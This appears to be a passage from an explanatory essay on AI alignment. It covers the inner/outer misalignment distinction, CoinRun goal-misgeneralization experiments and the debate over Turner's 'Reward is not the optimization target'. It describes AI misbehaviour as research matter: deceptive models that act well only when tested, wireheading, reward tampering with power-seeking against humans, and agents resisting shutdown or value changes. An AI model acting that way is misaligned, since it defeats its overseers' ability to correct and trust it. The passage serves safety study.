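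A commenter objected that we often do know what the reward would have been, because we can run the reward function on the new case or ask the people who gave the labels. His own concern was that the answer has no causal influence on the trained model. Two teams could run the same training with the same random choices and never encounter a farm, even though one team's reward function would give reward for merges on a farm and the other's would not. Both teams would end up with identical networks and the same farms, but sorting by objective would still class one failure as outer and the other as inner. Shah accepted this as another good reason to doubt the rule.

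Sorting failures by generalization avoids hypothetical situations. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. Shah likes that this rule points to remedies, since designers can respond to an outer failure by improving the feedback and to an inner one by training on more varied data or otherwise changing how the system generalizes.

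It is hard to say what counts as bad feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good pull requests and no others, both versions of the story are inner failures. If it also means rewarding them only when the system wrote them for the right reasons, the short version is ambiguous and the long version is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded work that the system did in order to deceive them. Almost everyone in Shah's group had called the long version inner. The rule also doesn't specify how much bad feedback makes a failure outer. For example, the programmers might have wrongly approved 3 pull requests out of 10,000, and those 3 might have only slightly encouraged what the system did later.

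Another commenter defended this way of sorting for systems whose reward depends only on outward behaviour. He counted both versions as inner failures because nobody can point to a moment in training when the system was rewarded for doing something its programmers didn't want. He thought the terms "inner" and "outer" lose their meaning once rewards also depend on a system's thoughts or motives. He added that rewarding outward behaviour alone is almost certainly a terrible plan.

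The remaining rule sorts failures by whether their primary cause was incorrect rewards or the inductive biases of training. Shah thinks this is better as an intuition but hard to make precise, because many failures have no single root cause. Rewards that took account of motives might have prevented the farms, and so might a network that generalized differently from the original rewards.

### Ngo's framings

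Shah took the rule about causes from Richard Ngo, whose essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) sets out what he calls three and a half definitions. The first is based on behaviour. Designers train a policy until it gets high reward, then put it in a new environment without retraining it. If it behaves incompetently, that is a failure of capability. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behaviour a high score, and inner if it would give it a low one. This definition again requires a reward in the new environment. Ngo thinks that is reasonable when the new environment is similar to the training environment, but he is most worried about policies that act competently in very different environments, where there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward.

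His framing by causes drops that requirement. Under it, researchers could measure how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if the inductive biases were so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. This improves on asking for a root cause, because researchers could in principle test it by retraining the system with corrected rewards. But the answer is a matter of degree, and it depends on what rewards the designers are able to give. Ngo points out that if people learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity, more failures will count as outer, which he welcomes because those failures would be easier to see and fix. A failure's classification can therefore change when somebody invents a new tool.

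Ngo prefers to ask what a policy is trying to achieve. He defines its goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how the policy values those outcomes. A policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. As evidence that networks can represent outcomes, he cites DeepMind's finding that an agent playing the video game Quake III had neurons that were active when its flag was taken or a teammate held a flag. Nobody knew exactly how those neurons affected the agent's behavior. The definition therefore assumes both that a policy has such goals and that researchers will learn to find them.

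The last framing covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If a policy's goals change easily in response to new rewards, those rewards are the main cause of a bad outcome, and Ngo calls it an online outer failure. If the goals are hard to change, the cause came before those rewards. Asked whether the cutoff is 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates, he answers that the concept describes a spectrum and doesn't need a cutoff.

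### Birth control and evolution

Disagreement about these labels is older than Shah's quiz. John Wentworth's post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) treats evolution as a training process that selects organisms for reproductive fitness. Humans use birth control, which lowers their fitness. Many people in the field would call this an inner failure, since humans want something other than what evolution selected for. Wentworth calls it an outer failure because fitness in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for fitness in the modern one. Birth control pills did not exist then, so wanting them did not reduce fitness, and even a perfectly fit ancestral human might have had desires that lead to using them today.

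Masturbation, by contrast, was always possible. Wentworth presumes that it wasted some reproductive effort, so a human who was optimal in the ancestral environment probably wouldn't do it. Evolution didn't produce that human, which makes this a true inner failure.

According to the general argument, a trained policy that behaves badly was either optimal in training or not. If it was optimal, the training objective and environment rewarded something unaligned. If it wasn't, the training process failed to find the best policy. So if outer alignment holds, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization, and a deceptive model that scores perfectly in training counts as an outer failure. One reader objected that this makes practically every problem that first appears in deployment an outer failure, because no training environment can include everything a system will meet.

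Hubinger replied that his definition applied only to the objective function, evaluated on deployment data as well as training data. A deceptive model has to misbehave on some input, so it can't be optimal on all of them. Deception is therefore always an inner failure under his definition. Wentworth and Hubinger put the same deceptive model in opposite categories, though they agreed about what it does.

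The discussion also raised a problem with the idea of being right on every input. A medical scan may not contain enough information to show whether a patient has cancer. Suppose 60 percent of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training data, but only 40 percent do in deployment. A program that must give one verdict for that scan should answer "cancer" in training and "no cancer" in deployment. Seeing every possible scan would not remove the difference, because the best answer depends on how often patients with that scan have cancer.

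In a later update to his post, Wentworth concluded that Hubinger and Ngo used "inner alignment" for errors of generalization, whether or not the model contained an optimizer. He thought their definitions divided the problem sensibly but had misleading names. Hubinger did not fully accept this account of his view, but he agreed that his notion of outer alignment excluded generalization errors and that such errors can occur without an optimizer inside the model. He also said that inner and outer alignment don't cover all alignment problems, which would leave some failures in neither category.

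Wentworth's rule can also be hard to apply, because it requires knowing whether a behaviour was optimal in training. One commenter, who said he had no medical education, guessed that masturbation might improve health or get rid of old sperm cells. If he were right, masturbation would no longer be an example of an inner failure.

### CoinRun

The standard example of an inner failure in a trained network is an experiment with the video game CoinRun, reported by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters then moved the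 coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

They also trained agents with randomly placed coins in some of the levels. When just 2 percent of the training levels had them, agents missed the coin much less often, and more randomization helped further. To estimate how often an agent hits the coin by accident, they measured how often one ran into an invisible coin. Even the agent that had seen coins only at the end of levels did somewhat better than this baseline, so it was not completely indifferent to them.

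The agent could have learned either to go right or to head for the wall. The experimenters tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, its network also had a critic, a part that estimates future reward and that training uses to improve the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to identify a single objective for the agent.

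Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new environment together with behaviour that a goal explains better than a fixed rule does. For a path τ through the environment, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side averages over many possible goals, and the right side over many possible fixed rules for reacting to what is nearby. They computed both for paths they had constructed in a simple grid. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorized a route and got lost had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The test shows that the definition can separate clear cases, but it doesn't establish that the CoinRun network had a goal.

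Shah thinks the CoinRun failure can be sorted cleanly, and most of the rules support this. The failure is inner under the objective rule because the reward is a line of code that is well defined wherever the coin is. It is also inner under the generalization rule if feedback only has to be right about results, because every reward in training was correct by that standard. If good feedback must also take the agent's reasons into account, the failure is outer, because training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin when it was only moving right. Wentworth would also have to call the failure outer if moving right was optimal on the training levels.

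| Rule | Farms, short version | Farms, long version | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| By objective | Depends on the objective chosen | Depends on the objective chosen | Inner |
| By generalization, judging results | Inner | Inner | Inner |
| By generalization, judging reasons too | Ambiguous | Outer | Outer |
| By cause | Unclear | Probably inner | Inner, unless the choice of levels is the cause |
| By whether the policy was optimal in training | Outer if it was | Outer if it was | Outer if it was |

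The 2 percent experiment is hard to classify by cause because it changed the training levels but kept the reward function and the network the same. The choice of training situations is therefore also a candidate cause, and a rule that offers only rewards and inductive biases has to count it as one of those two. The strict 2019 definition does not apply to the experiment, since that definition covers only models that search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

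Their other experiments show how much the label depends on the designers' intentions. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers meant "line". If they meant "yellow", the agent generalized correctly, even though its training and behaviour are the same in both cases.

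### Later work on goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and his co-authors repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. They then varied where the coin could appear in training. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level could then find coins anywhere. This suggests the failure is fairly easy to prevent when designers know which two things their training data doesn't separate.

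In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their ordinary agent with a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels and the program got it in 55.50 percent, so the agent's score alone is weak evidence of partial success. The extra 3.63 percentage points could come from avoiding monsters and lava, and in recorded runs the agent went past the coin and jumped against the far wall. These figures are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

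Their own method raised the score to 71.70 percent. It collected images from 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained on the new levels with that guess as its reward. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, without the human choice, reached 65.42 percent. The method is proprietary, and the ordinary agent never trained on the new levels. Still, the result shows that an agent can recover the missing distinction with very little information from a person.

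*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how training combines scores from different levels. Training usually aims for the highest average reward, but it can instead minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. Suppose a coin gives a reward of 1 and lies away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. A policy that always runs to the wall and misses that coin loses only 0.001 on average, so training for the highest average may never correct it. Its regret on that level is 1, the maximum possible. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training on randomized levels, though they did not always find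 policies that minimize the largest regret.

Training to minimize regret is hard to classify as an inner or an outer fix. CoinRun is the textbook inner failure, and the reward for the coin stays the same. But in the 2019 terms, the base objective of reinforcement learning is usually the expected return, so a team that switches to minimizing regret treats an inner failure by changing the base objective, which is on the outer side.

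### What the repairs assume

Shah suggests using the distinction to organize a plan instead of to sort failures. The designers decide what "good" feedback means, build a process that gives it, and look for new situations in which the system would act badly, to add these to training or change the network. The second step resembles outer alignment and the third resembles inner alignment. But if the designers decide that good feedback must take account of the system's motives, checking whether it is deceiving them becomes part of giving feedback, though many people would have called that inner alignment. Shah would rather avoid both terms and talk about things like the quality of the feedback, the range of the data, and information the model has that its overseers lack.

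His plan involves no claim about objectives inside the model, and because it doesn't label anything, it can't produce the contradiction in his quiz. It does assume that someone can say what good feedback is and that designers can find the dangerous situations before the system meets them. In CoinRun, they only had to move a coin, but a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test would be much harder to catch.

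Another repair keeps the labels but requires people to state beforehand what the reward function and the training process are each meant to do. Consider a system that is rewarded for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask easy questions. If the reward function was meant to penalize everything its designers would object to, it was incomplete and the failure is outer. If it was only meant to define good answers, and training was meant to keep the system within that narrow task, the failure is inner. People who adopt the same convention will agree on the label, but a different convention would reverse it without changing anything about the system. The repair also assumes that training can meet a requirement such as keeping the system on task, when nobody may know how to make it do so.

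Christiano considers inner and outer alignment useful for intuition but too imprecise as research problems. In *Low stakes alignment*, he instead focuses on situations where we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. He calls these situations low-stakes, and in his version of the problem designers keep retraining the system as it acts. He prefers this problem to "outer alignment" because the vaguer term might have led him to assume that models generalize correctly whenever the objective is good, or that they are "trying" to get a low loss.

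He also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and ρ the most that a single decision can cost. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the limit is 10 after 100 decisions and 100 after 10,000, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Gradient descent has a guarantee of this kind when the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). A neural network's loss is not convex, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar result. He also admits that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, so the designers would have to use an estimate.

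This is the most precise of the repairs, and it does not require the model to have an objective. It also deals with the complaint about hypothetical rewards, since a new situation soon produces real ones. But it makes the strong assumption that no AI system can quickly corrupt its training or take control from humans. Even if that is true, a situation might deteriorate seriously through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Shah notes that the real world is always high-stakes, so the division can't be used to sort actual failures. Christiano could define the low-stakes half, but he wrote that he did not quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes.

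Hubinger asks designers for a training story, which describes the particular model they hope to get and explains why training would produce it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) shows why this matters for language models. They list several things a capable language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a predictor of the world, an agent that minimizes its own loss, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Knowing that the model learned to predict text doesn't determine which of these it is. They choose the predictor as their goal and argue that training is more likely to produce it than many other goals because prediction is a simple objective.

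*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022), which a participant in a research training programme wrote and Hubinger did not vet, applies the format to several safety proposals. For each proposal, it examines how the desired model would work inside, why people should want it, what constraints training must satisfy, and what would push training towards this model over others that satisfy them. One proposal was to train an AI in environments that reward cooperation while inspecting it with transparency tools. Applying the format revealed vague arguments that such an AI would behave cooperatively, but no account of an internal algorithm that would keep it cooperative outside those environments. Sorting failures into inner and outer could not have revealed this gap, because no system had failed yet.

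The same questions would have been useful for CoinRun. A designer might have wanted an agent that looks for the coin and moves towards it, and might have expected training to produce one because only the coin gives a reward. But the designer could not have explained why training would not produce an agent that simply goes right, since that agent does just as well on every training level. The method assumes that people can describe the mechanism they want and know enough about inductive biases to predict what training will favour. Checking the prediction would require looking inside the network, and the distillation concluded in 2022 that existing transparency tools were not good enough for the plan it examined most closely.

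## "Reward is not the optimization target": the argument and its limits

A designer might expect CoinRun training to produce a coin-seeking agent because only the coin gives a reward. In July 2022 Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay against this kind of reasoning. He mainly disputed the stronger claim that a very capable agent would come to want the reward itself. Such an agent would wirehead, meaning it would seize the button or memory cell that delivers its reward and lose interest in the task.

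### Two claims

Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) will not come to value reward for its own sake above everything else. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. His example is someone who would rather have the brain's reward signal without pizza than pizza without the signal. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without searching for reward or representing it internally. The definition therefore assumes much less about a network than "mesa-objective" does, but we can apply it only where the agent has to choose between getting reward and doing the task.

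Turner also thinks reward is better understood as a reinforcement schedule, whose numbers determine how training changes the network. He thinks most practitioners instead read it as a utility function, which measures how good outcomes are relative to one another. On that reading, a reward for putting away trash measures how good it is to have the trash put away. The main exception he sees is reward shaping, where designers add rewards for steps towards a goal without valuing the steps themselves.

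The claim about what reward means can be true even if the prediction that agents won't optimize reward is false. Suppose a robot learns to pursue pressing its reward button, which gives ten times as much reward as tidying. The robot is then a reward optimizer, but nobody judged that pressing the button was ten times as good as tidying, because the number was only the output of a circuit, used to change some parameters.

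### What the formula does with reward

REINFORCE is one of the simplest methods for training a policy by reward. After the policy takes an action, the procedure changes the parameters by

Δθ = η × R × ∇log π(a|s)

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, η is the learning rate, R is the reward, and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. For a run of many actions, R is usually the run's total reward, and the procedure adds up the terms for all the actions.

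Reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. A reward of 10 moves the parameters ten times as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them where they are. The policy's only input is s, which includes the reward only if designers add it, for example by showing the agent its score. If they delete the code that computes the reward after training, a policy that doesn't take the reward as an input will act exactly as before.

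Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which amounts to McDermott's renaming test. He then asks why a robot that has learned to put trash in a can would seize its cognition-updater button. A robot that understood the button would know that pressing it would make the robot press it more in future, but the robot has no history of acting in order to be updated. The formula is consistent with this account, but it doesn't rule out a policy that pursues reward.

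### A robot with a reward button

Suppose a robot has two possible actions in each episode. Tidying pays 1 and pressing the reward button pays 10. The robot keeps a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(press) = e^z_press / (e^z_press + e^z_tidy)

At the start, the robot has a 0.0001 chance of pressing the button in each episode. If that chance stays fixed, the probability that it never presses the button in 1,000 episodes is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. In about nine out of ten such training runs, the reward of 10 has no effect on the robot because no update includes it.

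In the other runs, the robot presses at least once. For a press, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9999 for z_press and −0.9999 for z_tidy. With a learning rate of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so z_press rises by 0.9999 and z_tidy falls by the same amount. The gap between them changes by almost 2, which multiplies the odds of pressing by e^1.9998, or about 7.4. The chance of a press is now about 0.00074, so the expected wait for the next one drops from 10,000 episodes to roughly 1,350. After five or six presses in all, the robot will press more often than it tidies.

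Many practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, before they multiply. With a baseline of 1, the first press would multiply the odds by about 6 instead of 7.4, and tidying would produce no update.

The example supports Turner about actions that the agent never tries, however much they would pay. It supports his critics about actions that the agent does try, since a single accident can start a process that ends with the robot at the button. People who reason from averages will also side with the critics. If p is the chance of pressing, the average change per episode in the logarithm of the odds is

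0.1 × 2 × p × (1 − p) × (10 − 1) = 1.8p(1 − p)

This is always positive, so on average training pushes the robot towards the button from the first episode. At p = 0.0001 the average push is only about 0.00018, averaged over a few runs with a large push towards the button and many with a tiny push away from it.

The example of a robot with two separate scores leaves out generalization. In a neural network, different choices share parameters, so an update for tidying could also make pressing more or less likely, depending on how the network represents the two actions.

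The robot also illustrates a correction Turner made in November 2022. The original essay had claimed that in policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner withdrew this as not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. When our robot first pressed the button, its scores put the odds at about 10,000 to 1 in favour of tidying. It pressed the button only because of the random draw, and there was no button-seeking computation for the reward to reinforce, but the update still made pressing more probable.

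### Whether reward states how good outcomes are

Only the differences between values matter in a utility function, so someone who values two outcomes at 1 and 10 makes the same choices as someone who values them at 0 and 9. But if we subtract 1 from both of the robot's rewards, the same sequence of actions trains it differently. Each time the robot tidied, the reward of 1 made pressing slightly less likely, whereas a reward of 0 changes nothing. This favours Turner's view that the numbers act as settings for an update.

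The difference disappears on average because the average update depends only on the gap of 9 between the two rewards. A researcher studying the effect of training over very many samples can therefore treat reward much like a utility function, but one studying how a single reward changed a particular network can't.

Reinforcement learning researchers have their own version of this debate. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal, and tries to specify completely what goals must be like for this to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the same hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. In 2026 slides on human and animal agency, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the demand that reward provide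 simple signals for updating a learner from the demand that it be what the agent tries to achieve.

Even if every goal can be written as a reward, a given reward may not state a goal, because its designers may have chosen the numbers to help the agent learn rather than to rank outcomes. In Go, however, a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss ranks the outcomes just as the designers do. Turner allows for such cases, since he says that reading reward as utility is "usually inappropriate".

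### The argument from selection

Turner accepts that training selects for reward by keeping the changes that go with high reward, but thinks this doesn't show that the resulting policy will pursue reward. The same reasoning would predict that people pursue genetic fitness because evolution selected for it, and they don't. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, such as reaching red things in the maze where only the doors were red.

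The example of evolution shows that selection doesn't have to produce something that pursues what was selected for, but it doesn't show how often selection will. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI safety researcher, replies that evolution is a slow and fairly dumb optimizer that is still acting on humans. He expects future training algorithms to be much faster at discarding policies that miss out on reward, and to be able to use imagined data. Evolution could not prepare humans for sperm banks before they existed, but an algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in an imagined world that has them.

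Cohen's reply is a forecast, because it depends on how good future algorithms and their models will be. But Cohen identifies a real weakness in the analogy, because a training process that can simulate new situations can separate reward from the things that usually occur with it before the agent encounters such a situation in reality.

Training on a wide range of tasks could also separate a desire for reward from an interest in the tasks themselves. If an agent is trained to pick up trash, solve mazes and write sonnets, a desire for reward helps with all three, while an interest in trash helps with only one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, gives a similar reason why training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, namely that widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more circumstances. Turner acknowledged in the essay that training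 on varied tasks might strengthen thinking about reward through several tasks at once. He answered that training still selects equally hard for doing the rewarded activities, and that a desire for reward is only one of the motives that would lead an agent to do them. Which motive a network learns depends on its inductive biases, which the selection argument doesn't identify.

Even if Turner is right, the agent may still be dangerous. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) treats a goal as a list of reward values, one for each state of the world. Values for states outside the training data don't affect the rewards received in training, so if one list fits the training record, any list that shuffles those values fits it too. Under some simplifying assumptions, swapping two of these values can turn a goal that favours shutdown in a new situation into one that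 favours staying on. An agent could therefore resist being switched off without caring about its reward signal.

### The argument from convergence

Some learning procedures are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy that gets the most reward. Turner discusses one of them, value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to those that lead to it. If each step back keeps 90 percent of the value, a state worth 100 that lies twenty steps away adds about 12 to the value of the starting state. The agent then heads for that state if everything nearby is worth less. In Turner's example, drugs on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding, and after enough rounds the procedure has you cross the world to take them.

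These guarantees hold only if the calculation or the agent's experience covers every relevant state and action. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so capable agents won't explore this way and may never try wireheading. He concludes that the theorems do not apply to them "even in spirit".

This seems too strong for agents that train in simulation, where a fatal mistake only means a restart. The probability that our robot never presses the button is about 0.90 over 1,000 episodes, but about 0.40 over 10,000 and 0.004 over 100,000, even though repeated tidying makes pressing rarer. Whether an agent "never explores" an action therefore depends on how long it trains as well as how cautious it is.

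Turner had discussed exploration shortly before in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he imagined moving the reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the start of the game to the end. With the reward at the start, any reasonable procedure learns to stay put. After the move, an agent that explored enough would also learn a good policy, but a weaker one would not. "Reward is not the optimization target" uses the same dependence on exploration to argue for the opposite expectation about wireheading.

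The failure of the theorems removes a guarantee that agents will seek reward, but it doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely. An argument that it is unlikely would have to rest on how agents learn.

### The argument from early thoughts

When an agent is rewarded for putting trash away, Turner expects the reward to strengthen mostly what the agent is already attending to, such as the trash in front of it. By the time the agent understands reward, he argues, it will already have learned to care about other things. An agent early in training might in principle think "if putting trash away leads to reward, I should put it away", and the reward might then strengthen that way of thinking. Turner answers that an agent trained in a blue room might just as well think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, I should put it away". Nobody expects that agent to become obsessed with blue walls,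 and he asks why we should consider either thought in the first place.

Unlike reward, the blue of the walls doesn't depend on what the agent does, so attending to it doesn't help the agent choose. Attending to signs of reward may help a great deal when tasks change. The November correction also weakens the argument a little. If reward strengthens actions instead of the thoughts that came before them, an agent might be pushed towards the button without ever having thought about reward. Turner still held that networks change most easily in ways that build on concepts they already have, but this is a claim about particular networks and needs evidence from them.

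The argument is weakest for language models, which have usually been pretrained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before they are trained with it. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse what starting from a pretrained language model would change, and he revised his view on this point in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) predicts that reward-seeking will increase as models become more aware of their situation.

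### The argument from refusal

An agent that already cares about something other than reward has a reason not to become a reward optimizer. Suppose the robot wants the trash put away and understands how its training works. It can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce pressing and turn it into a robot that no longer tidies, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have. He suggests this is why people who care about their dogs don't usually wirehead, since the person they would become would no longer look after the dog.

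For this to work, the robot must acquire its interest in tidying, and enough foresight to protect that interest, before it presses the button very often. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. The agent's safety then depends partly on the designers, who would have to know in advance what all the buttons are.

The argument also assumes that the robot has values. A policy made of habits has no plan that the button could spoil, so it would have no reason to refuse to press it. It might still fail to press the button because it had never learned to, but this is the exploration argument again, which would stop working after the first few accidental presses.

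Refusal can lead to other problems. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control over the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking instead of reward-seeking, but the designers would lose control of the button either way. An agent with a long-term goal might also seek high reward throughout training as a means to that goal. Redwood Research suggests that the extra reasoning this requires, such as checking whether high reward still serves the goal, could fade if it is never used in training, leaving an agent that seeks reward or something close to it.

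### Agents that plan

A model-based agent uses a model to predict the consequences of its actions and chooses based on those predictions. If the tidying robot worked this way and correctly predicted a reward of 10 for pressing the button and 1 for tidying, it would press the button at the first opportunity, even if it had never pressed it by accident. Turner's argument from exploration doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent can learn what a button does by watching someone else press it or by reading the manual.

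The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) collects several cases of this kind. One answer describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which picks moves during its search by maximizing

Q(s,a) + u(s,a)

Q is the estimated chance of winning after a move, and u is a bonus for moves that the search has explored less. The estimates combine a learned prediction with the results of simulated games played to the end, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same answer mentions best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the system returns the one a reward model scores highest. Both systems do search for high reward when people use them.

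However, programmers wrote these searches by hand, and Turner's prediction is about what trained networks come to value. Neither system shows a network learning to want reward. How a planner treats its reward also depends heavily on what its model includes. AlphaGo's model contains only the board, so its search for winning positions can't include tampering with the computer that records the wins.

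Another answer in the discussion challenges Turner's argument about model-free methods, which don't build such a model. It describes two networks trained with REINFORCE to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. One network has no input and learns always to choose left. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, this network keeps choosing left. The other network has memory, receives the history of past rewards, and has trained through many such swaps. After a swap, it chooses wrongly a few times, say five, and then switches to the rewarded lever, even though its parameters are fixed.

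The network with memory has therefore learned to respond to reward, even though it was trained with a model-free method. So the training method alone doesn't show that the resulting policy ignores reward. The same answer draws an analogy with evolution, which produced humans who plan even though evolution itself doesn't.

The lever task does not show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, though. Pulling the rewarded lever is the network's whole task, so there is no way to offer it reward separately from the task. The network may not be planning either. According to the answer itself, a one-line rule that repeats or reverses the last choice depending on past rewards could replace the network and use a fraction of the compute. The network responds to reward partly because its designers made reward an input, which REINFORCE doesn't require.

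Human choices offer evidence for both sides. Another participant points out that people plan ahead for important decisions but often say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives users any experiences they like. He nevertheless believes that people optimize for reward, but badly, and that more rational people would do it better. Someone else replies that many very capable people choose what they care about over reward when the two conflict. Turner considers people who strongly value reward the best remaining evidence for reward optimizers. He guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing.

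### Cohen's argument

*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, makes the most developed case that advanced AI agents would seek reward. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. Everything in training fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward is whatever number the camera sends to the computer.

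An advanced agent should notice that both hypotheses are possible and test them, perhaps by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera. If the card works, the agent learns that it can get the maximum reward without improving the world. People might take the card away, so the agent has a reason to prevent that. Cohen expects it to use all the energy it can get to protect the source of its reward, including energy that humans would use to grow food.

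The argument depends on several conditions:

- The agent forms and tests hypotheses about its reward.
- It has no overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
- It cares about a long enough future that an experiment costs it little.
- Its actions make it possible to gain enough power.
- It can beat people who try to stop it.

Cohen says the conclusion fails for an agent that is short-sighted enough, since an experiment would use up too much of the time it cares about. He also doubts that moderately capable agents would behave this way, because people would shut them off, so their good behaviour today is only weak evidence against his conclusion.

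When asked about Turner's essay, Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward". He argued that an agent repeatedly put into new video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and can then interfere with that observation. He also asked whether an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. Turner's essay answers that an agent that tries very hard to put away trash would also get a lot of reward wherever reward depends on trash. The video game example supports Cohen better, because the agent can't know in advance what it will be rewarded for.

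Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen treats saying that an agent "believes reward comes from winning at chess" as equivalent to saying that it just wants to win at chess. He would therefore call a robot that tidies and ignores its reward button a reward maximizer with a strong bias towards one hypothesis about reward, while Turner wouldn't call it a reward optimizer at all. They also disagree about how strong that bias will be. Cohen thinks it would have to be enormous for the agent to ignore the possibility of interfering with its reward, while Turner expects ordinary training to produce an agent that cares about the task. Cohen's usage also builds more assumptions into the definition, because it describes every successful agent as holding some hypothesis about reward, and a policy made of habits need not hold one.

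### How much the essay covers

In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", with REINFORCE and the later, widely used PPO as examples. His original text was broader. He wrote that he had also considered a few model-based setups and thought the key lessons applied in general, although the setup would substantially affect which values an agent acquired. He also conceded that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly maximizes reward, would kill everyone and wirehead, but he considered this irrelevant in practice because he knew of no real training method that leads to AIXI as its limit.

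Critics reply that the essay now covers a narrow class of agents. One participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* complains that the essay has confused the debate by making strong claims about current AI that don't apply to the more capable systems people worry about. The class may not be small, because developers have used PPO to train language models on human ratings. Its boundary is also unclear. In the same discussion, one participant assumes that language models are model-free, and another strongly disagrees, saying they are model-based even before training on human ratings. A method can be model-free in the textbook sense while the network it trains contains a good model of the world.

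The note therefore limits Turner's prediction more than it might seem. It excludes agents that plan with a built-in model, and the lever example shows that a network trained with a model-free method can learn something similar. His claim about meaning is less affected, because the essay applies it to any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates, whatever goals the resulting network has.

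### Who held the view

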